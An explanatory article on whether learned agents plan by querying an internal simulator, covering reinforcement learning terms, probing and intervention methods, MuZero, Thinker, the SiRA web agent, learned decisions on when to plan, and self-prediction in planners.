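# Planner and simulator models of deliberation in learned systems

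## Background: policies, world models and planning

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a trained neural network is playing and pushes a box to the left. Before moving, it may have computed where the box would end up, done the same for a push to the right, and chosen the better push. Or it may have learned a good response to boards like this one during training and produced it without computing any alternative. The box moves left in both cases, so they can look identical from the outside.

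A planner and simulator model of deliberation describes an agent that tries out actions internally before choosing one. It splits the agent into a simulator, which predicts what each candidate action would lead to, and a planner, which proposes the candidates, compares the predictions and selects an action. This description is clearly correct for a chess program that engineers wrote in two such parts. It is much less clear when it fits a network that nobody built that way. Stating the question precisely requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning.

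### States, actions and policies

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Sokoban, it consists of the positions of the walls, marked squares, boxes and player. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here a step up, down, left or right. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. Sokoban is deterministic, so for each state and action, P is 1 for one next state and 0 for all others. If each push had a one in ten chance of failing, P would be 0.9 for the state with the box moved and 0.1 for the unchanged state.

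A policy maps the agent's situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a|h,g), where h is the history of what the agent has observed and done so far and g is the task. The policy uses the history because an agent often sees only part of the state. History can also help when the whole board is in view. For example, a run of failed pushes may be the only clue that the floor is slippery. The definition doesn't specify how the action is chosen, so a policy can be a table that lists one move for every board or a program that searches through thousands of continuations before each step.

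A simulator, or world model, takes a state and a candidate action and predicts what happens next. We can write it as P̂(s′|s,a), where the hat marks it as the agent's own, possibly wrong, estimate of P. Some simulators return every possible outcome with its probability (0.9 moved, 0.1 stuck), while others draw one outcome at random, with the right probabilities if the model is good.

Researchers also use "world model" more broadly than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates two senses of the term, one meaning mainly a compressed internal representation of the present situation and the other mainly a device for predicting how the situation will change. Zhu's definition covers both, so by that definition a network that only tracks where the boxes are already has a world model. A planner needs more than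 that, because a record of the present board does not contain the result of a push.

Policy and simulator are different functions, but they need not be different pieces of machinery. The probability that an agent in state s takes action a and then lands in s′ factorises as

p(a,s′|s) = π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a).

Zhu points out that a single joint model of actions and future observations can yield a policy, a forward prediction of what an action will do, or an inverse prediction of which action produced a change, depending on what one holds fixed. An observer can therefore always divide such a model's predictions mathematically into a policy and a simulator. That division alone is not evidence that the network computes the two separately, or that the policy ever uses the simulator.

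### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward over time. The quantity it tries to increase is the expected return, where the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state.

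An agent can become good at this without any separate world model. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and after each real step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. For example, a puzzle might give a reward of 1 when solved and 0 otherwise, with all estimates starting at zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the agent solves it, the estimate for the final push rises to 0.5. The next time the agent makes the push before that one, the estimate for that earlier push rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many games, the estimates for earlier and earlier pushes rise, until the agent reliably makes early pushes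 that lead to a reward only twenty moves later. No step of the procedure predicts a board, although the resulting behaviour looks like foresight. The agent corrects its estimates using transitions that really happened and chooses actions only by comparing stored numbers.

An agent of this sort is model-free, meaning its designers built and trained it without a separate world model. A model-based agent has one, either written by engineers or learned from experience. It can use the model in advance, practising on simulated games to improve a policy that later responds at once. Or it can use the model for decision-time planning, which starts when the agent meets a particular state and ends with an action for that state. In the puzzle, the agent would run each of the four possible steps through the simulator, follow the promising ones further, compare the resulting boards, and move. Many such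 programs then discard the comparison and start a new one at the next board.

It is easy to read too much into the word "model-free". It describes how people built and trained an agent, and they may have put no simulator in. Whether training nevertheless produced something inside the network that does a simulator's job is a question about the finished network, and the label cannot answer it. (The same caution applies the other way round. An agent may possess a perfectly good simulator and make a given choice without running it.)

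The idea that thinking might work by simulation is older than any of these methods. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism could carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, try out alternatives on it, and act on the best one before the real situation arrives. Someone designing a bridge, for example, can find out whether it will bear a train without building bridges to see which ones collapse. Craik meant "model" literally, as a physical system whose parts stand in relations similar to those in the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that its output follows the water level. He offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

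As Craik's example shows, a network can simulate the box puzzle without containing anything that resembles a grid. It is a simulator if some of its internal quantities change as the boxes would, and finding those quantities takes more than inspection.

### Activations, tokens and chains of thought

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, the numbers that define those operations, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. Given an input, the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer until it produces an output. The activations change with the input, so if the network works out anything about a particular board, it must do so in the activations.

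Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how activations move through a transformer. The network holds a vector, or list of numbers, at each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. An attention module first brings in information from other positions, then a multi-layer perceptron transforms what is at that position and adds the result. The vector at any depth is therefore the original input plus everything that earlier components have added. A single entry in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries, instead of reading the numbers one at a time.

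A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the terms above, the model is already a policy, with the text as the history and tokens as the actions. To act on anything besides text, the model needs more code around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. It assembles the prompts, calls outside tools, and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

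The training objective is to predict the next token, with no explicit term for simulation or planning. But as Zhu observes, the text people write is full of events, actions and consequences, and what the model has to predict depends on where the text breaks off. Training therefore gives the model practice at predicting both consequences, as after "she pushed the box into the corner, and", and actions, as after "the box was blocking the door, so she".

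A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. When a user describes a Sokoban board and asks for the next move, the model may first write that pushing the box left would trap it and that pushing it up would keep the path clear, then answer "up". Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, but each token it writes becomes input to the following runs, so the text can carry intermediate results forward. A language model might therefore weigh options in two places, the written text and the hidden activations. Reading the activations takes special tools, whereas anyone can read the text, though it may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

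### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for reading activations is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe is a small second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text: one can take its activations and train a classifier to predict parts of speech from them, although nobody asked the network for grammar. A linear probe computes

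ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the vector of activations at some layer, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction.

For the box puzzle, researchers might run the network on several thousand boards, record the activations at one layer, and label each board with the square the box occupies five moves later. They train the probe on some of the boards and test it on the rest. If it predicts the square well on the test boards, the activations contain information about where the box is going, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

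A probe's success at predicting where a box will be in five moves does not show that the network looked ahead and acted on what it found. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, as Barez and colleagues point out. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the label, for instance that boxes near a marked square tend to end up on it. And a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself from a copy of the board in the network's activations, in which case it has found no prediction in the network. This is possible because the board is the network's input, and the board together with some knowledge of how the network plays largely determines where the box will be.

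One partial remedy is to keep the probe simple, which is why researchers prefer linear probes. Another is the control task, in which researchers train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, most of its success reflects its own capacity to memorise. Researchers can also train a probe on the activations of an untrained network. This baseline is important in the puzzle because it shows how much of the future can be recovered from the board alone. These checks make it more credible that the information is present, but they do not show whether the network uses it. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

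To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and watch the behaviour. The simplest change is removal. If w is the direction a probe has found, they subtract from h whatever lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4), with only the first entry set to zero. If the network now plays worse, the deleted information probably mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage anything else. If it plays as well as before, the result is ambiguous, because a network may store the same information in several places.

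In patching, researchers run the network on one board, copy the relevant part of its activations, and use it to replace the corresponding part while the network processes a second board. If play on the second board shifts towards moves that would suit the first, the network uses the copied activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation in one kind of case minus the average in another, such as boards where the network later pushes left and boards where it later pushes up.

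Interventions of this kind are much better evidence than probes, but people sometimes conclude too much from them. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use, and that a direction that works on one task may fail on another. Claims about planning need further evidence. Suppose researchers replace "this box goes left" with "this box goes up" in the activations, and the network then walks round the box and pushes it up. They have found an internal variable that concerns a future push and controls the moves leading to it. But a network could have such a variable without computing what a push to the right would do. To show that it compared options, researchers would need to find in the activations the pushes it did not make, along with their predicted results, and show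 that changing one of those results changes the choice.

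## How a planner uses a simulator to choose an action

When engineers build an agent as a planner and a simulator, the program keeps the options it rejected in memory with their predicted results, so nobody has to search its activations for them. A programmer can change one of those results and see whether the choice changes. Programs like this show, step by step, what it would mean for another network to plan.

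### The loop

When an agent in state s has to act, the planner proposes candidate actions. For each candidate a, it queries the simulator with s and a, and the simulator returns a predicted next state, or several with their probabilities. The planner scores each predicted state by how well it serves the goal. It then either sends more queries, perhaps starting from one of the predicted states to look a step further ahead, or performs the action with the best score. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, calls the short version of this loop the propose–simulate–score pattern.

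A planner that looks one step ahead and then stops chooses

a* = argmax Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here argmax picks the proposed action for which the sum is largest, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The reward for reaching s′ is r(s′), and V(s′) is an estimate of the value of s′, which stands in for everything that happens after the planner stops looking. For a rollout of several steps, the planner multiplies the probabilities along the path, adds up the discounted rewards, and puts V at the end. A planner that could follow every sequence of actions to the end of the task would not need V. But with four possible moves at each of twenty steps there are about a trillion sequences, so a practical planner has to be selective about what it proposes and has to estimate the rest. (A longer rollout also needs some assumption about what the agent itself will do later on.)

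The score can be crude. In one test from *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark for world models, a model that handles both images and text proposes actions. A separate world model predicts the view that would follow each action, and the first model picks the action whose predicted view is closest to the goal.

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut has proposed a broader definition of deliberation that does not require a simulator. In his definition, a deliberation generates candidate proposals, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and turns the outcome into activity in the environment. A reaction is the degenerate case with exactly one candidate, so there are no alternatives to choose between. Sourbut accepts that this definition covers practically everything, since even a rock counts as a reaction whose one candidate is its usual behavior. The definition becomes useful when there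 are at least two candidates.

A planner with a simulator is one kind of deliberator, which judges each candidate action by predicting what it leads to. A Q-learning agent that looks up its stored estimates for four moves and picks the move with the highest also deliberates in Sourbut's sense, because it has four proposals and a criterion, but it never predicts the board that a move would produce. Evidence that a network compares options is therefore not enough to show that it simulates anything.

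Sourbut also thinks that discussions of the subject overemphasise promotion and neglect the quality of proposals. This seems right for planners too, since even an accurate simulator can't lead an agent to an option that its planner never proposed.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can choose A, which yields a certain reward of 5, or B, which yields either 10 or nothing. The simulator assigns a probability of 0.6 to the reward of 10. The planner values B at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, compares this with 5, and chooses B. If the simulator's probability is right, B is the correct choice even when it yields nothing.

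Now suppose the true chance is 0.4. B is then worth 4, and by choosing it the agent gets 1 less on average than it would from A. The planner reasoned correctly, since it proposed both options, calculated their values properly and chose the larger. The mistake is in the simulator, and more thinking time would not help, because further queries to the same simulator would return the same 0.6. The planner can also be at fault. If a third option C paid 7 and the planner never proposed it, the agent would miss it even with a perfect simulator.

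The example also provides a test of whether an agent is planning. If the simulator's estimate changes from 0.6 to 0.4 while the world stays the same, the planner now values B at 4 and immediately switches to A, without any new experience. An agent with a stored response, which picks B because B was rewarded in training, keeps picking B until it is retrained, because its choice doesn't depend on the estimate.

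*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate what future decisions would lead to. It draws on two-stage tasks, in which the first choice determines, with some probability, which options come next. An agent that plans should change its first choice when those probabilities or the second-stage payoffs change, and the abstract treats this sensitivity as evidence of simulation. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and that planning follows. Against this, the abstract argues that if planning means simulating options to find out what they are worth, it is part of deliberation.

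This kind of sensitivity is weaker evidence when the agent has had time to experience the change, since a model-free agent also adjusts after enough trials. Editing the simulator's estimate directly avoids this problem, but a network that had learned the rule "take B if the estimate is above 0.5, otherwise A" would still pass the test without calculating what B is worth. Changing the payoffs as well could reveal such a rule. If A's payoff were 7, a planner would choose B only if the estimate were above 0.7, while the fixed rule would still switch at 0.5.

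### Tree search over a learned model

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator because programmers had given it the rules of each game. MuZero instead plans with a simulator that it learns from play (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

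MuZero consists of three learned functions:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The function h turns the program's observations so far into a hidden state s₀, which is a block of numbers. The simulator, g, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and returns an estimate of its value and a probability for each move. These probabilities guide which moves the planner proposes.

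The planner, unlike these functions, is an algorithm that people wrote, called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of imagined positions with s₀ at the root. For every move in the tree it records a visit count N, the average value Q of the rollouts that went through that move, and the probability P that f gave it. The program then repeats a cycle that Schrittwieser and colleagues call a simulation. Starting from the root, it moves down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest

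Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves at that position, and c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. Moves that have done well score highly, and so do promising moves that the search has hardly tried. When it reaches a move with no result on record, it queries g once, applies f to the new hidden state, and adds that state to the tree. Finally it works back up the path and updates every average with the rewards along the way and the new value estimate.

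For example, the search in the box puzzle might have run nine simulations, eight of a push to the left (Q = 0.6, P = 0.7) and one of a push up (Q = 0.5, P = 0.3). Left scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9, or about 0.89. Up scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2, or about 1.06, so the tenth simulation tries up despite its lower average. If that simulation returns a value of 0.3, the average for up falls to 0.4, and the next simulation tries left again. In this way the program uses most of its queries on good moves without dropping the others too early. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, it selects a move with probability proportional to the move's number of visits.

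During training, MuZero replays recorded games through g in five-step stretches. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match the outcomes, and the move probabilities match the visit counts from the search. This objective doesn't require a hidden state to encode a board. As Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to accurate planning. Someone who searched the hidden states for a legible chessboard might not find one, even though the engineers built the simulator deliberately.

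In Go, the learned simulator worked about as well as the real rules. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength, and it kept improving when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, more search helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which means choosing a move using f's output alone. They conclude that by the end of training the policy had learned to provide the benefits of search without searching. So a program can run a working planner and simulator before every move and, in some games, still get most of its skill from a response it could have produced without them.

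The search had still contributed to that skill during training. In Ms. Pacman, the team switched to Q-learning with no search but kept the network size and amount of training the same. The resulting agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### Learning how to query

MuZero learned only its simulator and the estimates that guide its search, while people wrote the search procedure. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to do the planning too. They gave the agent a learned simulator and let it work out how to use it.

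Before every real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps. In each one, it picks an action, which goes to the simulator instead of the game, and decides whether to return to the real present and start a new rollout. It must return after five steps into an imagined future because the simulator becomes less reliable further out. The twentieth action goes to the real game. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so they benefit the agent only by leading to better real moves. An ordinary model-free learning method trains the whole sequence, and the agent can learn to use tree search, follow some other procedure, or ignore the simulator.

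At each step the agent receives a short summary of its rollouts, so it doesn't have to remember everything it has imagined. The summary lists the number of visits and the average and best predicted return for each available move. It also includes move probabilities and a value estimate from a simpler policy. When Chung and colleagues removed both the summaries of past rollouts and the agent's memory, it failed to learn to plan because it could no longer compare one rollout with another. Memory alone was enough to replace the summaries, but not when they also removed the simpler policy and its value estimates.

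In Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames of play, against 56.7% for the same learning method without the simulator. But the two agents differ in more than planning, because the first also receives the simulator's hidden state. A better comparison varies only the number of imaginary steps the trained agent takes at test time. The agent solved fewer levels with fewer steps, so its choices depended on its queries to the simulator. DRC, a network with no separate simulator, solved 93% of levels after the same amount of play, according to its designers.

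Because all queries pass through an interface, Chung and colleagues could also display what the agent had imagined. In one position, the agent ran four rollouts that pushed different boxes towards their targets, then followed the third for its next five moves, probably because that rollout had a high predicted return. The agent had also learned to abandon a rollout when it reached a position it could not recover from, which standard tree search does not do. Ten steps per move worked as well as twenty in this puzzle.

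The agent's median score on the 57 Atari games was 261% of the human benchmark with the simulator and 102% without it. The simulator helped most in shooting games, where it is probably useful to predict how fast objects will move. It did not help in Q*bert, where the player makes a real decision only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan covers only one decision.

### A language model in every role

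Planning before acting is attractive on the web because some actions, such as submitting an order, are irreversible. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) gives this as a reason for having a language model simulate and score the results of each candidate action before the agent acts. Deng, Hou and colleagues built a fuller system on the same principle in *SimuRA* (2025) and have since renamed it SiRA.

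SiRA uses the language model gpt-4o in five roles, each with its own prompt. An encoder summarises the web page in words, and a policy suggests actions in words, such as selecting the tab with the cheapest flights. A world model predicts the summary of the page that each action would lead to, a critic judges how close that page is to the goal, and an actor turns the chosen suggestion into a specific click. At each step, the system samples 20 suggestions from the policy, merges the duplicates, predicts one step ahead for each distinct action, and samples 20 judgements from the critic for each predicted page.

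The matched baseline has the same encoder, memory, policy and actor, but carries out the first action the policy suggests. In Sourbut's terms, this is a reaction. Deng and colleagues compared the two on 90 questions about live flight searches, 100 questions that require facts from several websites, and 100 general tasks on simulated websites. They also tested BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source web agent.

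| Task | BrowsingAgent | SiRA, first suggestion | SiRA, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight searches | 0.0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| Questions across several websites | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| General web tasks | 12.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

SiRA answered 14.4% of questions correctly without simulation and 32.2% with it, a rise from 13 correct answers to 29. This comparison is better evidence about planning than the headline rise from BrowsingAgent's 0% to 32.2%. BrowsingAgent failed because 93.3% of its runs ended in action errors, compared with 1.1% for SiRA without simulation. Much of the gain from simulation seems to come from getting stuck less often, since the share of runs that ended in repeated actions fell from 44.4% to 18.9%. The improvements on the first two tasks are statistically significant. On the general web tasks, the difference is only 4 successes in 100, and Deng and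 colleagues report no significance test for it.

It is less clear that simulation caused the improvement. The full planner draws 20 suggestions and judges each result 20 times, whereas the baseline draws one suggestion and doesn't judge it. Having several options and a critic might have helped even if the system had never predicted a page. The experiment doesn't include a version that scores the 20 suggestions directly, without the world model, so it doesn't separate the benefit of deliberating from the benefit of simulating.

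Deng and colleagues also tried the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which write long chains of thought, as planners without a simulator. o1 answered 1.1% of the flight questions and o3-mini answered 3.3%. In *SiRA*, the project page under the system's new name, Deng, Hou and colleagues infer that more internal computation is no substitute for explicit simulation. Two early reasoning models, tested with prompts the team had been using with gpt-4o, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. SiRA did worse on the multi-website questions with newer versions of gpt-4o, and Deng and colleagues think this may be because the model's responses to the same prompts changed. The scores may therefore depend heavily on how well a prompt suits a model.

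SiRA also looks only one step ahead. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the 2024 web agent gets worse as it simulates further ahead, so longer rollouts might not have helped.

### Whether to query again

All three systems do a fixed amount of planning. MuZero runs its 800 simulations even when only one move makes sense, and SiRA draws 20 suggestions even when the next click is obvious. A better planner would stop when further queries were no longer worth the time.

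Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the standard approach to this problem, which researchers call meta-reasoning, in 1991. They treat a computation as an action with a cost. Its benefit comes entirely from the chance that it will lead to a better choice in the world. The net value of a query is

E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost

where Q(a) is the planner's present estimate for each option, Q′(a) is the estimate it will have after the query, and E averages over the possible answers.

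Suppose again that A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, but that B's 0.6 chance of success is a rough estimate. A more detailed rollout would give either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. The planner would choose B, worth 8, if the result were 0.8, and A, worth 5, if it were 0.4, for an average of 6.5. Choosing B straight away is worth 6, so the rollout is worth running if it uses resources worth less than 0.5. If A were worth only 3, the planner would choose B after either result, and the rollout would be worth nothing, however much it narrowed down B's chances.

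This calculation assumes that the answers are accurate. If the simulator is wrong, extra queries can make a planner more confident in a bad choice. Working out the exact value of a query can also take more computation than the query itself, because it means considering every possible answer and what the planner would do next.

An agent can learn from experience when planning is worth the time. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a small policy to choose between following a reactive policy and calling a planner with a short, medium or long horizon. The reactive policy needs no planning time but is competent only in situations like those it trained on. Each action takes 1 unit of time, and planning adds 0.5 for every step of the plan, so planning and carrying out ten steps takes 15 units. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) takes a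 related approach for language models, adding a learned component that decides when and how deeply to plan.

The reactive policy consists of four networks. When they are uncertain or choose different actions, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The policy that decides whether to plan receives this uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous decision and a short history of all three. It doesn't receive the state of the world directly, because unfamiliar states would then be unfamiliar inputs for it too, as they are for the reactive policy.

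Labiosa and Hanna tested it on five tasks and compared it with agents that always reacted or always planned with the same horizon. The scores are average total costs, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed horizon | Reactive share of learned choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
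| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

The learned policy scored highest on every task, though only narrowly on the door and continuous navigation tasks. The largest absolute gain was in the box task, a small version of Sokoban in which a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Always planning with a short horizon scored −306.1 on this task, far worse than never planning, because each plan lowered the agent's score and the plans were too short to contain a solution. Without the uncertainty signal, the learned policy's score on this task fell from −24.3 to −73.9.

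When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the agent reacted without planning more often, even in some situations where it reacted badly, because a poor action could do less harm than the time needed to find a good one. The proportions of short, medium and long plans hardly changed. The agent had learned when to plan, but it seems not to have learned how far ahead to plan. Random disturbances to its actions also made it react more, mainly in place of making long plans. The agent carries out a whole plan before reconsidering, so errors build up along the way.

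These results come from favourable conditions. The planner had a perfect simulator, and in the main comparison the reactive policy had trained on exactly half of the tasks. Labiosa and Hanna say the main assumption to relax is the perfect simulator, because an agent with a learned simulator would also have to judge how far to trust it.

In a final experiment on the box, door and maze tasks, the reactive policy kept learning by imitating the planner's actions. The agent planned in unfamiliar situations, and each plan became training data for the reactive policy. As those situations became familiar, the agent's uncertainty fell and it planned less often. By the end of training, it had stopped planning and was solving the tasks with responses copied from its earlier plans.

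## When the simulator has to include the planner's own future choices

Any planner that looks several steps ahead has to predict what the agent itself will do after its first move, and a model of walls and boxes cannot do that. A planner that looks one step ahead and then relies on a value estimate needs this prediction too, because the value of a position depends on how well the agent will play from there. MuZero learned its value estimates from its own games, so they are already based on MuZero choosing the later moves.

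Suppose option A gives a reward of 7 and ends the task, while option B gives no immediate reward but leads to a choice between rewards of 10 and 2. If the planner assumes that the agent will choose the larger reward, B is worth 10, so the planner picks B. Now suppose the planner has a self-model, a part that predicts the agent's own future choices, and that it assigns each later option a probability of one half. B is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the planner picks A, even though only the prediction about the agent has changed and the facts about the world are the same.

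In general, a planner with a self-model values a later state as

V(s) = Σ π̂(a|s) · Q(s,a)

where π̂ is its estimate of its own policy, just as P̂ was its estimate of how the world works. A planner that assumes good choices uses max Q(s,a) instead. If p is the predicted probability of taking the 10, B is worth 2 + 8p, which is more than 7 only if p is above 0.625.

The value of 6 allows for the chance that the agent won't take the 10 when the time comes, because it may have to choose in a hurry or be unable to tell the options apart. If it takes the 10 only half the time, a planner that assumes it always will loses 1 on average by choosing B. If it would always take the 10, a planner that uses the pessimistic self-model loses 3 by passing up B. People face the same problem when they expect to be weak-willed. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the usual objections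 don't justify a blanket ban on using such forecasts in deliberation, although the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person still have some independent weight.

### Three meanings of self-simulation

"Simulating its own planning" can mean three things. The least demanding is simulating the world under a fixed policy that the planner assumes it will follow, such as always making the best move or always moving at random. The planner never checks whether this assumption is true. Chess programs do this when they assume best play by both sides.

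Self-prediction means estimating what the agent will do. The estimate can be wrong, and it should change when the agent changes. Self-prediction does not require reasoning, since a table of the agent's past choices would be enough.

In simulated deliberation, the planner works through the proposals, queries and comparisons it would make at the later choice. This predicts both the choice and how the agent would reach it, so it could show what would happen if the agent had less time to think.

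An ideal planner with a perfect simulator and unlimited time would get the same answer from all three methods, so its behaviour can't reveal which one it uses. The methods can give different answers when an agent has limits. Suppose an agent normally takes the option worth 10 but, when rushed, takes the nearer option, which is worth 2. The agent would forecast 10 for a rushed choice if it assumed best play or used a self-model trained only on unhurried choices. It would forecast 2 if it simulated the rushed deliberation. A self-model trained on enough rushed choices would also give 2, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that an agent simulated its own thinking.

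### The regress

A planner that simulates itself planning has to simulate a planner that does the same. Suppose the agent has four options at every step and n steps left. It makes one query for each option, and after each query it simulates its next deliberation in full. The number of queries is

T(n) = 4 · (1 + T(n−1)), with T(0) = 0

which gives 4 queries for one step, 20 for two, 84 for three and about 1.5 trillion for twenty.

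These numbers are finite because each imagined deliberation has one fewer step to consider than the one containing it. If the task has no last step, every imagined planner has as many steps left to consider as the real one, so the calculation never ends. The same happens if a planner tries to simulate its own current deliberation, because the simulation would have to contain a complete copy of itself.

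One way to end the regress is to replace the imagined planner with a self-model that uses less compute and returns an action immediately. Another is to limit the depth of planning. A planner that looks five steps ahead might imagine a later self that looks four steps ahead, and so on down to one that only reacts. Such an agent underestimates how far ahead it will plan later, because it will look five steps ahead again at its next choice.

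The third way is to look for a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after the agent has taken it into account. If F(p) is the probability that the agent takes an action when its planner assumes that probability is p, a fixed point satisfies p = F(p). This method needs no nesting, but the equation may have several solutions. Suppose an agent gains from practising only if it practises two days running, and its self-model makes the same forecast for every day. Practising today is worthwhile if the agent expects to practise tomorrow and a waste if it expects to be idle, so either forecast comes true.

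There may also be no solution. An agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts makes every definite prediction false, although a forecast of exactly 50% for each action can still be right if the agent responds by tossing a coin. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that it is not always possible to predict a free agent's action, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent never acts at random. But an observer can still predict the contrary agent's action correctly if they keep the prediction from the agent.

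### Learning a cheap self-model

Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, compared two self-models that take little enough computation to run at every imagined step. Their agent tries to reach a goal in a bounded arena without being caught by a predator. The planner draws four first moves from the self-model, because the agent can move in any direction and the planner can't try them all. It extends each one with the self-model's average move, up to four steps deep. A learned world model predicts the positions and rewards.

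The "shared policy" agent uses its ordinary model-free policy as the self-model. The "dual policy" agent has a separate network that learns to reproduce the actions the agent actually took. The two self-models can differ if something besides the policy sometimes controls the agent. To create this situation, Yoo and colleagues added a reflex that makes the agent freeze or flee when the predator comes too close.

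The table gives the percentage of trials in which each agent reached the goal. The first three rows are for agents without a reflex.

| Setting | No planning | Shared policy | Dual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | 62.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Medium map | 27.5 | 56.4 | 87.4 |
| Large map | 7.7 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| Freezing reflex | 41.7 | 72.4 | 80.7 |
| Fleeing reflex | 97.9 | 97.8 | 92.6 |

The result for the freezing reflex is consistent with self-prediction helping. A planner that doesn't account for the reflex may choose a route that passes close to the predator and then swerves away, but the agent freezes when it gets close. A self-model trained on the agent's real behaviour can learn to predict the freezing.

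With the fleeing reflex, the separate self-model did worse, and deaths rose from 2.0% to 6.4%. Yoo and colleagues had expected no benefit here, because fleeing is close to what the policy would do anyway, but that doesn't explain why deaths rose.

The differences are largest on the bigger maps, where there was no reflex to predict. Yoo and colleagues attribute them to better exploration, since the model-free policy tends to settle on a single rewarding route. But better exploration comes from proposing more varied actions, which is different from predicting later choices accurately. In these agents one network both proposes actions and predicts later choices, so the two effects can't be separated using the scores. All the tests also used the same kind of arena.

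The separate network had about half as many parameters as the policy, and smaller versions worked better. So at least in this task, a useful self-model can be much simpler than the agent it describes.

### Deciding when to imagine one's own behaviour

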